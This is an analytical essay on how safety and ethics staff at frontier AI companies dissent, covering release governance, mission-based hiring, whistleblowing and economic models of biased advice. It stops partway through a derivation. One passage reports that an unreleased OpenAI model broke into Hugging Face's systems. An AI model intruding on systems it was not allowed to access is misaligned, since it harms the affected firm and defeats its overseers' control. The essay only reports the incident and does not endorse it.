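# Dissenting staff in AI safety and ethics roles

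## What safety and ethics staff do, and what it means for them to dissent

Frontier AI companies, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their safety and ethics staff work to find, measure, report or reduce the harm that the company's own systems could do. These staff include engineers who test models before release, researchers who study how to keep models under control, analysts who watch for misuse, and ethicists who review products and research for bias and other harms. Their employer pays them to report problems with its main product, and the people who must act on those reports often have the most to gain from releasing the product on time.

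Safety and ethics staff dissent when they tell those in charge that a decision, a plan or the firm's whole mission is wrong. A tester who reports a dangerous result is only doing her job. She dissents when a manager draws one conclusion from the result and she insists on another.

### The work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for handling risks of severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Staff test new frontier models for three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping with biological and chemical weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. They begin with automated tests, for which OpenAI sets warning levels in advance, and can go on to slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by experts to get dangerous help out of the model. They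 use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to learn what a determined attacker could extract. The biological tests cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to the release of the agent. The results go into a Capabilities Report. A Safeguards Report then lists the ways harm could still occur, the protections against each, and the remaining risk.

Other teams work before and after these tests. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described alignment research, which studies how to make systems consistently follow human intent, and platform safety teams, which write the usage policies, monitor how people use the models, act against abuse and pass on what they learn. Since the summer of 2026, some staff have also been on call during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated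 monitors that page the safety, security and research teams when a model seems to be crossing a security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Much of the work at Anthropic ends in a Risk Report. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months, and its own experts write the draft. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by the research institute GovAI, Risk Reports differ from system cards, the technical documents that companies publish about individual models, by adding an assessment of overall risk and the company's reasons for going ahead. Such assessments depend a good deal on judgement. When Anthropic (2026) decided in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, it admitted that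 ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it published a separate report on the model's sabotage risk. The more a safety finding depends on judgement, the more it matters who makes that judgement and whether colleagues who disagree say so.

Ethics staff mostly deal with smaller and more immediate harms, such as a system that treats one group of people worse than another. Their work overlaps with that of the safety teams, and both face the same difficulty when a finding is inconvenient.

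### Who can delay a release

Very few of these people can stop a release on their own. At OpenAI, test reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from several departments, which can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. The chief executive or a designee then decides. OpenAI says that leadership appoints the panel's members for one-year terms and may act without the panel, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. OpenAI named Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, to chair it. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and the board can reverse a decision.

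These rules are changing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, still refers readers to them for release decisions, and adds that OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review before it could move from research to internal use, and again before public release. The advisory panel and the board committee kept their roles.

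At Anthropic, experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision to approve or reject it. They then send the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with power to appoint directors. The criticism therefore reaches people outside management, though normally after the decision. The board and the Trust must give their approval only where Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other developers' models already pose.

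Delays do happen. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and later held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, told reporters that work would stay stopped for as long as it took to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Outsiders cannot tell from such announcements whether staff pressed reluctant leaders to delay or the leaders already wanted to.

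Leaders also control the budget. The chief executive of OpenAI decides what resources safety work gets and can reorganise the teams that do it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and split the work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Even with a strong case, a safety team that cannot make the decision itself has to persuade someone who usually controls the team's future.

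### What the firms say they are for

OpenAI says its mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Anthropic says its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and in its scaling policy it aims to make sure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs".

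Each firm's mission has two parts: AI should benefit humanity, and the firm itself should build very capable AI now, in competition with others. Hardly anyone would object to the first part. Anthropic defends the second by arguing that if one developer paused while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An employee can fully share the goal of benefiting humanity and still think this argument is false. The question of whether safety staff "believe in the mission" is therefore ambiguous, and an employer who asks it in a job interview may get a sincere yes from someone who thinks the company should not exist.

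### Three depths of disagreement

The shallowest disagreements concern a method or a single launch. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that the omission had made little difference. An evaluator who notices such an omission can object that the test understates the danger, and a better test would largely settle the matter. A complaint about a launch can also be a dispute over facts. Platformer's 2024 newsletter article *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts one from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who said some employees believed that Microsoft had put a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, and records could in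 principle show who was right.

More testing does less to settle disagreements over pace and priorities, because these are about how much risk to accept and who should bear the burden of caution. Two people may accept every test result and still differ over how long to wait before the next model, or how much computing power to move from products to safety research. Kokotajlo also said that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first to AGI. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that in 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed a petition for "pacing the frontier". Anthropic acknowledges that safety goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

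At the deepest level of dissent, a staff member thinks the firm should not be building this technology at all. Suppose an Anthropic researcher concludes that nobody knows how to control the systems the company hopes to build, and that its work makes competitors move faster. She rejects the company's justification that less careful developers would otherwise lead, and improving the next release would not resolve her objection.

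The companies' procedures handle some of these disagreements better than others. OpenAI's advisory panel can ask for another test or a stronger safeguard, and is supposed to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, which suits an objection to a launch. The closest OpenAI comes to addressing deeper objections is its commitment in the 2025 framework to halt development at a "Critical" level of danger until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic goes somewhat further, since it must explain in its Risk Reports whether the benefits justify the risks, but the chief executive is still one of the two people who approve the answer. Someone who objects to the mission may therefore present the objection as a complaint about a test, which will at least get a hearing. Managers who suspect this may start to discount complaints about tests, including genuine ones.

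### Voice, exit and loyalty

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of what people do when an organisation they belong to goes wrong. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain in order to change it, which he called voice. Hirschman had been puzzled that the Nigerian railways served their customers badly and did not improve when lorries began to compete with them. He argued that the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained the loudest, had moved their goods to the roads. Easy exit can therefore remove the people whose complaints might have improved the organisation. But the threat of exit also makes voice more effective, because managers listen more to people they could lose.

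Curi's 2026 reporting fits the second half of this. Top AI researchers are so scarce that pay packages for a few of them have reached hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep such people. Staff said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but attributed the company's positions to the progress of the technology. A policy analyst or an ethics reviewer may not have the bargaining power of a star scientist.

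Hirschman uses "loyalty" to mean the attachment that makes a member stay and complain when leaving would be easier. This is almost the opposite of the everyday sense, in which a loyal employee keeps quiet. Two of his other observations are closely relevant to safety staff. The first is that resigning does not let people escape the effects of some organisations. An official who thinks a war disastrous will live with its consequences in or out of office, and may stay for fear that things would go worse without him. The second is that officials in the Johnson administration who doubted the Vietnam War took on the role of official dissenter, so their colleagues learned to predict what they would say and could discount it. A company that employs people to raise concerns risks discounting them in the same way.

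Staff can also combine voice and exit. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in 2026 and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. Several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns.

### Dissent, whistleblowing and leaking

Dissent means expressing disagreement, with or without accusing anyone of misconduct. Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, such as a director, a regulator or, in some cases, the press. Leaking means passing on confidential information without permission, for any reason. An evaluator who tells the chief executive that a launch is premature is dissenting. If she tells the board that a manager has hidden a test result, she is whistleblowing but not leaking. An engineer who gives a competitor a model's design is leaking, but is neither dissenting nor whistleblowing. Cases are harder when the categories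 overlap, as when someone gives a journalist a confidential safety report because the board has ignored it.

Firms have serious reasons to guard information. Anthropic's grounds for redacting its public Risk Reports include trade secrets, legal duties, personal privacy and the danger that someone could use the details to cause harm. A precise account of how to defeat a safeguard, for example, is useful to both the public and attackers. But confidentiality also weakens honest critics, who are easy to dismiss if they go public without details and may be leaking if they include them. In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer found few specifics in their charges but acknowledged that the agreements might explain why.

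Retaliation is punishment for raising a concern, such as dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or exclusion from the work. Whether such treatment is retaliation depends on the employer's reason, which outsiders seldom see. When OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, for example, it alleged that they had mishandled sensitive information. The law and the companies' own policies protect some kinds of report but not others. If a dismissal leads the remaining staff to stop raising concerns, it has a chilling effect even if the employer's stated reason was true.

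### Three questions and the evidence on them

Three questions follow: whether safety and ethics staff need to believe in the company's mission, what discourages them from contradicting its leaders, and what keeps them willing to do so.

No single kind of evidence answers all three questions. Arguments and formal models can show under what assumptions a leader gains from an adviser who disagrees, but not whether OpenAI or Anthropic meets them. Experiments on groups can isolate a lone dissenter's effect on a decision, though the participants are often strangers with no career at stake. Surveys and interviews record the reasons real employees give for keeping quiet, which may differ from their actual reasons, and the most frightened employees may not respond. Case reports from AI companies are the most directly relevant, but they over-represent disputes that became public, and the two sides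 usually disagree about the motive. Spaceflight, nuclear regulation and finance have had formal channels for dissent long enough to show how such channels fail, but their pace of work and their regulators differ from those of AI firms. Company policies and statutes establish what an employee may claim, but don't show whether anyone would dare to claim it.

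## Arguments for and against requiring safety staff to believe in the mission

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell applicants for every role that they want people who believe in the mission. A sales manager who believes in the product does no obvious harm, but belief might make an evaluator worse at her job, which is to notice when the product is dangerous.

### What the companies ask of applicants

OpenAI's *Interview guide* lists "alignment with our mission and values" among the things the company looks for, and describes dedication to the mission as the one thing all its employees have in common. Recruiting advice from OpenAI (2025) says the company wants people "inspired by this mission". The company asks for less in its advertisement for a safety job. *Researcher, Alignment* calls for a team player with strong engineering skills who would like to make AI models trustworthy, safe and reliable,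 and mentions the mission only in the standard description of the company at the end. Someone who thinks OpenAI should not exist could meet every listed requirement, but would still have to pass the interviews.

Anthropic is more insistent. Its careers page, *Join the team*, calls the mission "the final arbiter in our decisions" and credits it with creating trust and letting staff act quickly together. Every candidate has a culture interview with an employee. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one applicant remembered the interviewer asking how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Other applicants remembered a milder question about safety decisions that cost revenue. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that they had admitted they would be unhappy and that the interviewer had not seemed to like the answer.

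This is an unusual test of loyalty, because the approved answer is to accept the end of the company's business. It favours people who would put safety above the value of their own shares, a good quality in an evaluator. But in the imagined case the company has decided to stop, so a candidate can answer well without revealing what she would do if she thought Anthropic should stop and its leaders disagreed.

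### The case for shared belief

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worked at OpenAI before he helped found Anthropic. Eastern Eye reports that he later called it "incredibly unproductive" to argue endlessly with another organisation's vision. He has a point, because if a researcher reopens the question of whether to build AI at all in every launch review, the review may never get to the test results. But his remark is advice to dissenters, who may well do better elsewhere. It doesn't show that the company is better off when they leave, and in this case OpenAI lost a critic who became a competitor.

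A more practical argument for the requirement is that safety staff see unreleased models and know how to get around the safeguards. An employee who thinks her employer is endangering the world has a motive to slow its work down or tell outsiders about it. Companies have reason to worry about this, because people who fear an AI catastrophe have openly debated whether to take such jobs in order to keep watch and raise the alarm, and some have discussed secretly passing information to allies.

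However, belief in the mission seems a poor guide to who will leak. Someone devoted to benefiting humanity who decides that the leaders have betrayed that goal may feel more entitled to call a journalist than a colleague who sees the work as just a job. Employers also lose trust in people because of what they do, whatever they believe. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said the company had objected to how much he talked to outside safety groups, while OpenAI cited mishandled sensitive information. A company can limit access to files, record who opens them and enforce its confidentiality rules without asking about anyone's convictions, and these measures also work against leakers who did well in the culture interview.

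Requiring belief in the mission could also make safety staff less credible to the engineers they need to persuade, who may dismiss a warning from someone who was always going to give it. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and criticised the company's safety culture. In a reply included in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the criticism substantive. He added that Robinson had no "ideological lens", had not arrived with fixed opinions about existential risk (the risk that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future), and was not, as far as he knew, an effective altruist. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI a grave threat.

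Achiam evidently found the warning easier to believe because of who gave it. This supports the claim that people listen less to critics with known prior commitments. It is weaker support for hiring believers, because Achiam praised an open mind, and an employee with great faith in OpenAI's mission doesn't have one either.

A critic who accepts the company's goal can also argue from its leaders' own premises. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, does this in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, which discusses a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated. Under the draft, the federal government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary proved to a single court in Washington that there was an imminent risk. Wiblin pointed out that Amodei puts the chance of AI going very badly at 25%, and wondered why a company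 with that view would make it so hard to halt training. He urged Anthropic's staff to press the point internally. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part of the bill that overrides state laws, though apparently not in the way Wiblin most wanted. The draft had also caused public anger, so it is hard to tell how much the quality of the argument mattered.

An opponent of the whole enterprise could have made the same argument word for word, but managers may suspect that no concession would satisfy her and so see little reason to offer one.

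The last argument for requiring belief is that believers are more likely to stay. When Meta was hiring away researchers in 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". Gizmodo noted that he also said in the memo that OpenAI was reviewing pay across its research organisation. Amodei said Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission", which he thought nobody could buy. Fortune (2025) reported figures that seem to support his view. Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%.

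I would not put much weight on these numbers, and neither should a company deciding whom to hire as an evaluator.

The retention figures cover all employees, with no separate figure for safety staff, and the companies differ in pay and growth as well as in conviction. Google DeepMind, which is part of a very large advertising business, had a retention rate within two percentage points of Anthropic's. An employee who stays for years without contradicting anyone also counts as a success by this measure.

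### The case against it

If a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon gives an ambiguous result, an evaluator with no special attachment to her employer weighs the danger of release against the commercial cost of a delay. A colleague who believes the world is safer when their company leads also worries that a delay would help less careful rivals catch up. He will therefore want stronger evidence before he recommends stopping, and the more sincere his belief, the stronger the evidence will have to be.

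This is not irrational if his belief is true. But employees at several competing companies believe the same about their own employer, and they cannot all be right. A reader made this point in a comment on Vojta Kovařík's *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay about how a company can take risks that almost nobody working there would choose. Mowshowitz, who rates Anthropic's safety culture above its rivals', reports meeting staff there who believed they would muddle through because they were better at execution than other companies. This is his impression from conversations, and nobody has measured how common the attitude is.

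Kovařík focuses more on who gets hired. Suppose a plan carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and people's estimates of the risk vary at random around the truth. If the company hires only those who think the risk is low enough to accept, its staff will sincerely believe that the plan is fine. Five candidates might estimate the risk at 1%, 4%, 10%, 15% and 20%, which average to the correct 10%. If only the first two are willing to work on the plan, or only they pass the interview, the average inside the company is 2.5%. Asking more of the staff for their opinion would not correct this error, because it comes from the selection and can occur without anyone lying or suppressing anything.

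The example assumes that applicants are right on average. If people who apply for safety jobs tend to exaggerate the danger, the same filter would bring the company closer to the truth. Nobody knows the true risk, so nobody can say whether the filter makes the company's view more or less accurate. Either way, agreement among staff who were chosen for agreeing is weak evidence that they are right.

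Kovařík describes two further mechanisms. An employee who expects the company to replace her with someone compliant may think objecting is pointless unless others join in. And if different teams each hold one piece of the evidence, they may all miss the risk. He offers these mechanisms as proof that such a company is possible, but does not claim that they dominate at real companies. He also notes that the employee has a reason to object anyway, because replacing her causes delay and probably brings in someone less skilled.

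An OpenAI employee who posts as leogao replied with some guesses. Leogao wrote that selective hiring is "very real", but mostly because people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, while those who do join often become very stressed and leave. Leogao guessed that splitting up information had mattered little so far, and that dismissals for caring about extinction risk were rare, with one complicated exception. Worried staff more often left because they felt sidelined. The comment does not cover the three dismissals of October 2026. Leogao also thought that most people at OpenAI did not regard extinction as a serious possibility, and that a company which roughly doubled every year could not keep everyone in agreement. If so, dedication to the mission is much less uniform than OpenAI tells applicants, and most of those who lack it see their work as simply a job, while few are critics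 who would say "do not build this".

Departures can narrow the range of opinion further. In May 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left. Six months earlier, about 95% of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman, whom it had just dismissed. Four of the eight appear not to have signed. They left for different reasons, and OpenAI reportedly dismissed one of them over an alleged leak, but their departures removed several members of a very small minority.

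Money and friendship make it harder still to give unwelcome advice. OpenAI offers an alignment researcher between $295,000 and $500,000 a year, plus equity. Anthropic has more than 2,500 employees and was aiming for a stock market listing at a value of $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). An evaluator there who recommends a long delay just before the listing may lose a large sum herself, and so may her closest friends.

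This affects a sceptic who holds shares as much as a believer, so strictly it is an argument about how to pay safety staff. But it also affects whether interviews can identify believers. The Next Web quotes a developer's view that nobody can really test conviction while pay is this high. Axios, citing Bloomberg, reports that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching or mock interviews. A candidate can rehearse an answer about worthless stock as easily as a coding problem, so a mission interview may reject honest sceptics and pass well-prepared candidates who only want the money.

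### Hiring people who object

When a reader asked in 2018 whether companies should hire only people who share their purpose, Adam Grant, an organisational psychologist at the Wharton School, replied that every workplace needs a few people who object to its mission. As Fessler reports in *This is why your company may need grumpy employees*, Grant accepts that motivation suffers when too few employees care about the mission. When too many do, he thinks the company becomes prone to groupthink, in which a close-knit group stops examining its own assumptions, and staff spread the purpose without asking about side effects. He would count on objectors to foresee the harm and act to prevent it. He suggests creating a job called "Mission Critic" and asking applicants to say whom the mission might hurt.

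Grant's advice is for companies in general, and Fessler's account of it contains no data. An AI company would have at least two problems in following it. Colleagues might soon discount a person with the title of Mission Critic, as happened to Hirschman's official dissenters, and the company would have trouble finding someone to take the job.

People who worry about AI have argued for years over whether to work at frontier companies. Opponents say that these companies mainly speed up progress towards machines nobody can control, and that most safety work done there helps sell the next model or makes its release easier to defend. Training models on human feedback, for example, is a safety technique that also made chatbots commercially useful. These critics believe that every safety job at such a company contributes to the harm, and that newcomers who hope to change the company will probably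 adopt its views instead.

Defenders of these jobs reply that some research needs access to unreleased models and large amounts of computing power, and that good ideas reach the product sooner when the person who has them works at the company. They also say that if a worried person turns down the job, a less worried one will take it. Careers advisers with the same fears often take a middle position, recommending some jobs that directly reduce the risk of catastrophe, warning against jobs that mainly speed up development, and telling people to be ready to leave.

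The two sides also disagree about whether insiders are well placed to blow the whistle. The opponents give three reasons for doubt. First, companies will show the most important information only to senior people, so a new recruit is unlikely to learn anything that senior colleagues with concerns don't already know. Second, a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, because even an employer who cannot legally dismiss her can move her away from sensitive work. Knowing this, she may wait until it is too late. Third, there may never be a clear moment to act, since evidence that seems overwhelming to her may not persuade a politician.

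The first reason is weaker for an evaluator than for most new recruits, because testing unreleased models is her job. The second is a serious objection to joining in order to blow the whistle, but a weaker one to ordinary dissent, which she can repeat at every launch. The third applies at least as much to outsiders, and an insider can meanwhile leave a written record of what she told her managers and when.

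People who accept the case against taking safety jobs at AI companies mostly don't apply for them. Those who do apply have usually persuaded themselves that the company, or at least their own role in it, does more good than harm. The applicant pool therefore contains few outright opponents, and would even if companies never asked about the mission. An employer that wanted opponents on its safety staff would have to seek them out and offer something to make the job worth taking, perhaps a guaranteed right to address the board.

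Objectors may also not remain opponents once they are hired. People adopt the opinions of colleagues they like and respect, sometimes because the colleagues have good arguments. An engineer who has lunch every day with someone worried about AI may start to worry too, but one sceptic among hundreds of believers will probably change more than they do. A company that hired objectors for their independence would need to keep them in touch with people outside it, and such contact makes employers nervous about leaks.

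### Doubts about the pace and doubts about the enterprise

Most of the arguments for requiring belief apply only weakly to someone who just thinks the company is moving too fast. She wants it to succeed, so she has no motive to sabotage it. She can argue from the company's own goals, and a decision to slow down would satisfy her. The companies already employ many such people, including signatories of the 2026 petition for "pacing the frontier". In November 2026 The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* relayed an Axios report that researchers at both companies feared their new internal models were too powerful to use safely and accused managers of putting the race first. A manager might hold it against them that their fears reached the press, but people with doubts about pace can evidently still do confidential work. A company that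 screened out everyone with such doubts would lose some of its most experienced staff.

Someone who rejects the whole enterprise is a harder case. Worries about leaks and obstruction are most reasonable about her, and she is more likely to resign. Her advice may also be less informative. If she would oppose every release, the chief executive learns nothing about a particular model from her opposition to its release. Economists have studied this problem with formal models of advice.

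Yet the case against requiring belief is also strongest for outright opponents. Staff who only doubt the pace usually accept Anthropic's argument for staying at the frontier, and people who accept it are badly placed to check it. An opponent has every reason to look for flaws. She may be more useful reviewing the company's overall case for going ahead than running its biological tests, where competent staff ought to get the same numbers whatever they believe.

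A middle position would require safety staff to share the aim of preventing harm but leave them free to reject the company's strategy. The management writer Michael Roberto (2018) takes a similar view of hiring in general. He thinks new employees should share the organisation's values and believe in its mission, but that it is healthy for them to have different views about how to achieve it.

At an AI company, whom Roberto's rule excludes depends on how the mission is worded. OpenAI's official mission is only to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, so a person who wants nobody to build AGI for fifty years could sincerely endorse it and satisfy the rule. The *Interview guide*, however, gives the mission as "to build safe artificial intelligence that benefits all of humanity". Because this wording makes building AI part of the goal, the same person would have to lie or withdraw her application.

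Requiring staff only to share the aim of preventing harm avoids this difficulty, and OpenAI's advert for an alignment researcher comes close to doing so. But an opponent of the mission who shares that aim might still exaggerate a test result to stop a launch, just as a believer might play one down to save it. An interviewer could test for this by asking each candidate what result would lead her to call one model safer than another, and what result would lead her to recommend a halt. An opponent who could not answer the first question would be a poor evaluator, as would a believer who could not answer the second.

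## What economic models say about advisers who disagree with their chief

Economists have studied how much a chief can learn from advisers who disagree with him, and which advisers he should therefore appoint. Their models usually have a chief who must make a decision and an adviser who knows, or could find out, something relevant to it. Each pursues his own goals and anticipates how the other will react. The economist looks for an equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing only his own behavior.

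The results depend heavily on whether the adviser and the chief differ in their beliefs or their aims. They differ in beliefs if learning all the facts would bring them to agree, and in aims if they would still disagree. Suppose an evaluator wants to delay a release and her chief does not, an argument that may sound the same in a meeting whichever the reason. If both would accept a 1% chance of a serious accident, but she puts the chance at 5% and he puts it at 0.1%, they differ in their beliefs. If both put it at 1% and only he finds that acceptable, they differ in their aims.

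### Different aims make advice vague

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied an adviser who knows the truth but wants a somewhat different decision from the chief. She faces no direct penalty for what she says, and the chief cannot check it.

In the standard example, the danger of a new model, θ, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The chief wants the level of precaution, a, to match the danger, so his loss is (a − θ)². The evaluator wants slightly more precaution, θ + b, so her loss is (a − θ − b)². If he believed whatever number she reported, she would report θ + b. He would expect this and subtract b, so she would add more, and he could soon learn nothing from her number.

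She can still tell him credibly that the danger falls within some range, if the ranges are the right size. When he hears only the range, the chief sets precaution at the middle of it. At the border between two ranges the evaluator must have no reason to prefer one message to the other, so her ideal level there, which is b above the border, has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. This makes each range 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the lowest has length L, they fill the whole interval when

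NL + 2bN(N − 1) = 1.

L has to be positive, so the evaluator can use N different messages only if

2bN(N − 1) < 1.

The chief's average squared error is then

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the error from having only N categories, and the second is the extra error from their unequal lengths.

With b = 0.05, the evaluator can use at most three messages, because 2 × 0.05 × 3 × 2 = 0.6 is below the limit of 1, while the same calculation for four messages gives 1.2. The three messages cover the ranges of roughly 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1. The chief's error is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 without the evaluator. With b = 0.3, even two messages are too many (the calculation again gives 1.2), so the evaluator can tell the chief nothing useful and his error stays at 0.083. The same is true whenever b is at least a quarter of the scale.

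Because the ranges are unequal, an evaluator on a safety team who wants more caution than her chief can reassure him quite precisely but can warn him only vaguely, since "high" covers more than half the scale. The pattern reverses for an evaluator who wants less caution than the chief, perhaps because she holds a lot of shares, so a warning from her would be precise and credible.

The formula gives the best case, but there are also equilibria with fewer messages, including one in which the chief ignores everything the adviser says. Crawford and Sobel showed that, before the adviser learns the truth, both sides would prefer the equilibrium with the most messages, and that the chief does better in that equilibrium when their aims are closer. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected errors in their proof that such equilibria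 exist, without changing the theorem. Laboratory experiments in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* confirmed that people pass on less information when their interests diverge, although they were consistently more honest than the theory predicts.

Later work found ways to get more information from a biased adviser. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) found that a small chance of a message being garbled can make both sides better off at almost any level of bias. Because a reassuring message might be a garbled warning, the chief responds to it with slightly more caution, which gives the adviser less reason to exaggerate. Companies are unlikely to garble their safety reports on purpose, but an earlier result by Wojciech Olszewski, which Blume and colleagues review, is more practical. He found that an adviser who also wants a reputation for honesty reveals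 everything if she cares about it enough. An evaluator who expects to work with the same people for years has some reason to want that reputation.

### Why paying for agreement produces flattery

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser distorts her advice because she wants a different decision from her chief. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed that the way a firm pays people can distort their advice even if they have no stake in the decision. The firm has to reward good work to get an employee to investigate thoroughly. But as Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the model, if the employee's estimate and the boss's rougher one are all anyone will ever know about the truth, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's estimate.

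This would do no harm if the employee had no idea what the boss thought. Her best guess at his estimate would be her honest estimate of the truth, and she would have to do the work to form one. The problem arises when she can guess his opinion another way, such as from a remark in a meeting.

A calculation simpler than Prendergast's own shows how large the effect can be. Let S be an evaluator's test result, which equals the true danger plus an error with variance s². The chief's own estimate has an error with variance t². She has also picked up an impression, M, of what he thinks, which differs from his real opinion by an error with variance v². Assume that the errors are independent and that neither has any other information. If the firm pays her for matching his opinion, her best report is

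wM + (1 − w)S, where w = (s² + t²)/(s² + t² + v²).

If she wanted only to get the danger right, she would give M a weight of s²/(s² + t² + v²).

Suppose her test is fairly accurate (s² = 1), the chief's estimate is poor (t² = 4), and she has a good idea of his views (v² = 1). An honest evaluator would put five-sixths of the weight on her test and one-sixth on what she thinks his opinion is. An evaluator who wants her bonus would reverse these weights. If she knew his opinion exactly, she would repeat it back to him and have no reason to run the test. Under the formula, she also departs further from honesty the worse the chief's judgement is.

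Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to use less incentive pay to keep its employees honest, even though they will then work less hard. He also expected flattery to make firms more centralised.

For safety staff, the crucial assumption is that nobody will learn the truth later. Someone who predicts how many users will report a fault can check the reports, but someone who judges that an AI model has a 2% chance of enabling a catastrophe will probably never find out whether 2% was right. Her managers then have little to judge her by except whether the figure seems reasonable to them. On this economic model, the managers' opinion of the risk should not affect her bonus or promotion. It would also help if the chief executive didn't reveal his view of a launch until he had read the safety report, though a chief who has publicly committed to a launch date has already revealed it.

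The conflict between effort and honesty may not be inevitable. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argued that a well-designed contract can get both from the same employee. Ambition can also lead employees to disagree with their boss. In Kim and Ryu's *Yes-Men and No-Men*, an employee who alone knows how good her information is may defy the boss to look talented. A chief who openly rewards dissent should expect some disagreement of this kind, and he cannot easily tell it from sincere disagreement.

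### Two partisans instead of one neutral investigator

In *Advocates* (1999), Dewatripont and Tirole asked whether an organisation that needs evidence on both sides of a question should have one neutral person gather it all or employ a partisan for each side. Courts use partisans when they hear a prosecutor and a defence lawyer.

Suppose a company is running a limited trial of an AI model. It could release the model to everyone or withdraw it. There may be evidence for release and, separately, evidence for withdrawal. Searching for either kind takes effort K and succeeds with probability x. If both searches succeed, the findings cancel out and the trial continues, as it does if both fail. The company cannot fine anyone or observe how hard anyone searched, so it can only pay a bonus, w, that depends on the final decision.

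A neutral investigator would get the bonus whenever the company ended the trial one way or the other. If she makes one search, she earns it with probability x. If she makes both, she earns it only when exactly one succeeds, which has probability 2x(1 − x). The second search therefore adds just x(1 − 2x) to her chances, since it may turn up something that cancels her first finding. To make it worth her while, the company must pay

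w ≥ K/[x(1 − 2x)].

An advocate gets a bonus only if her own side wins. If the other advocate is also searching, she wins with probability x(1 − x), so the company needs to pay her

w ≥ K/[x(1 − x)].

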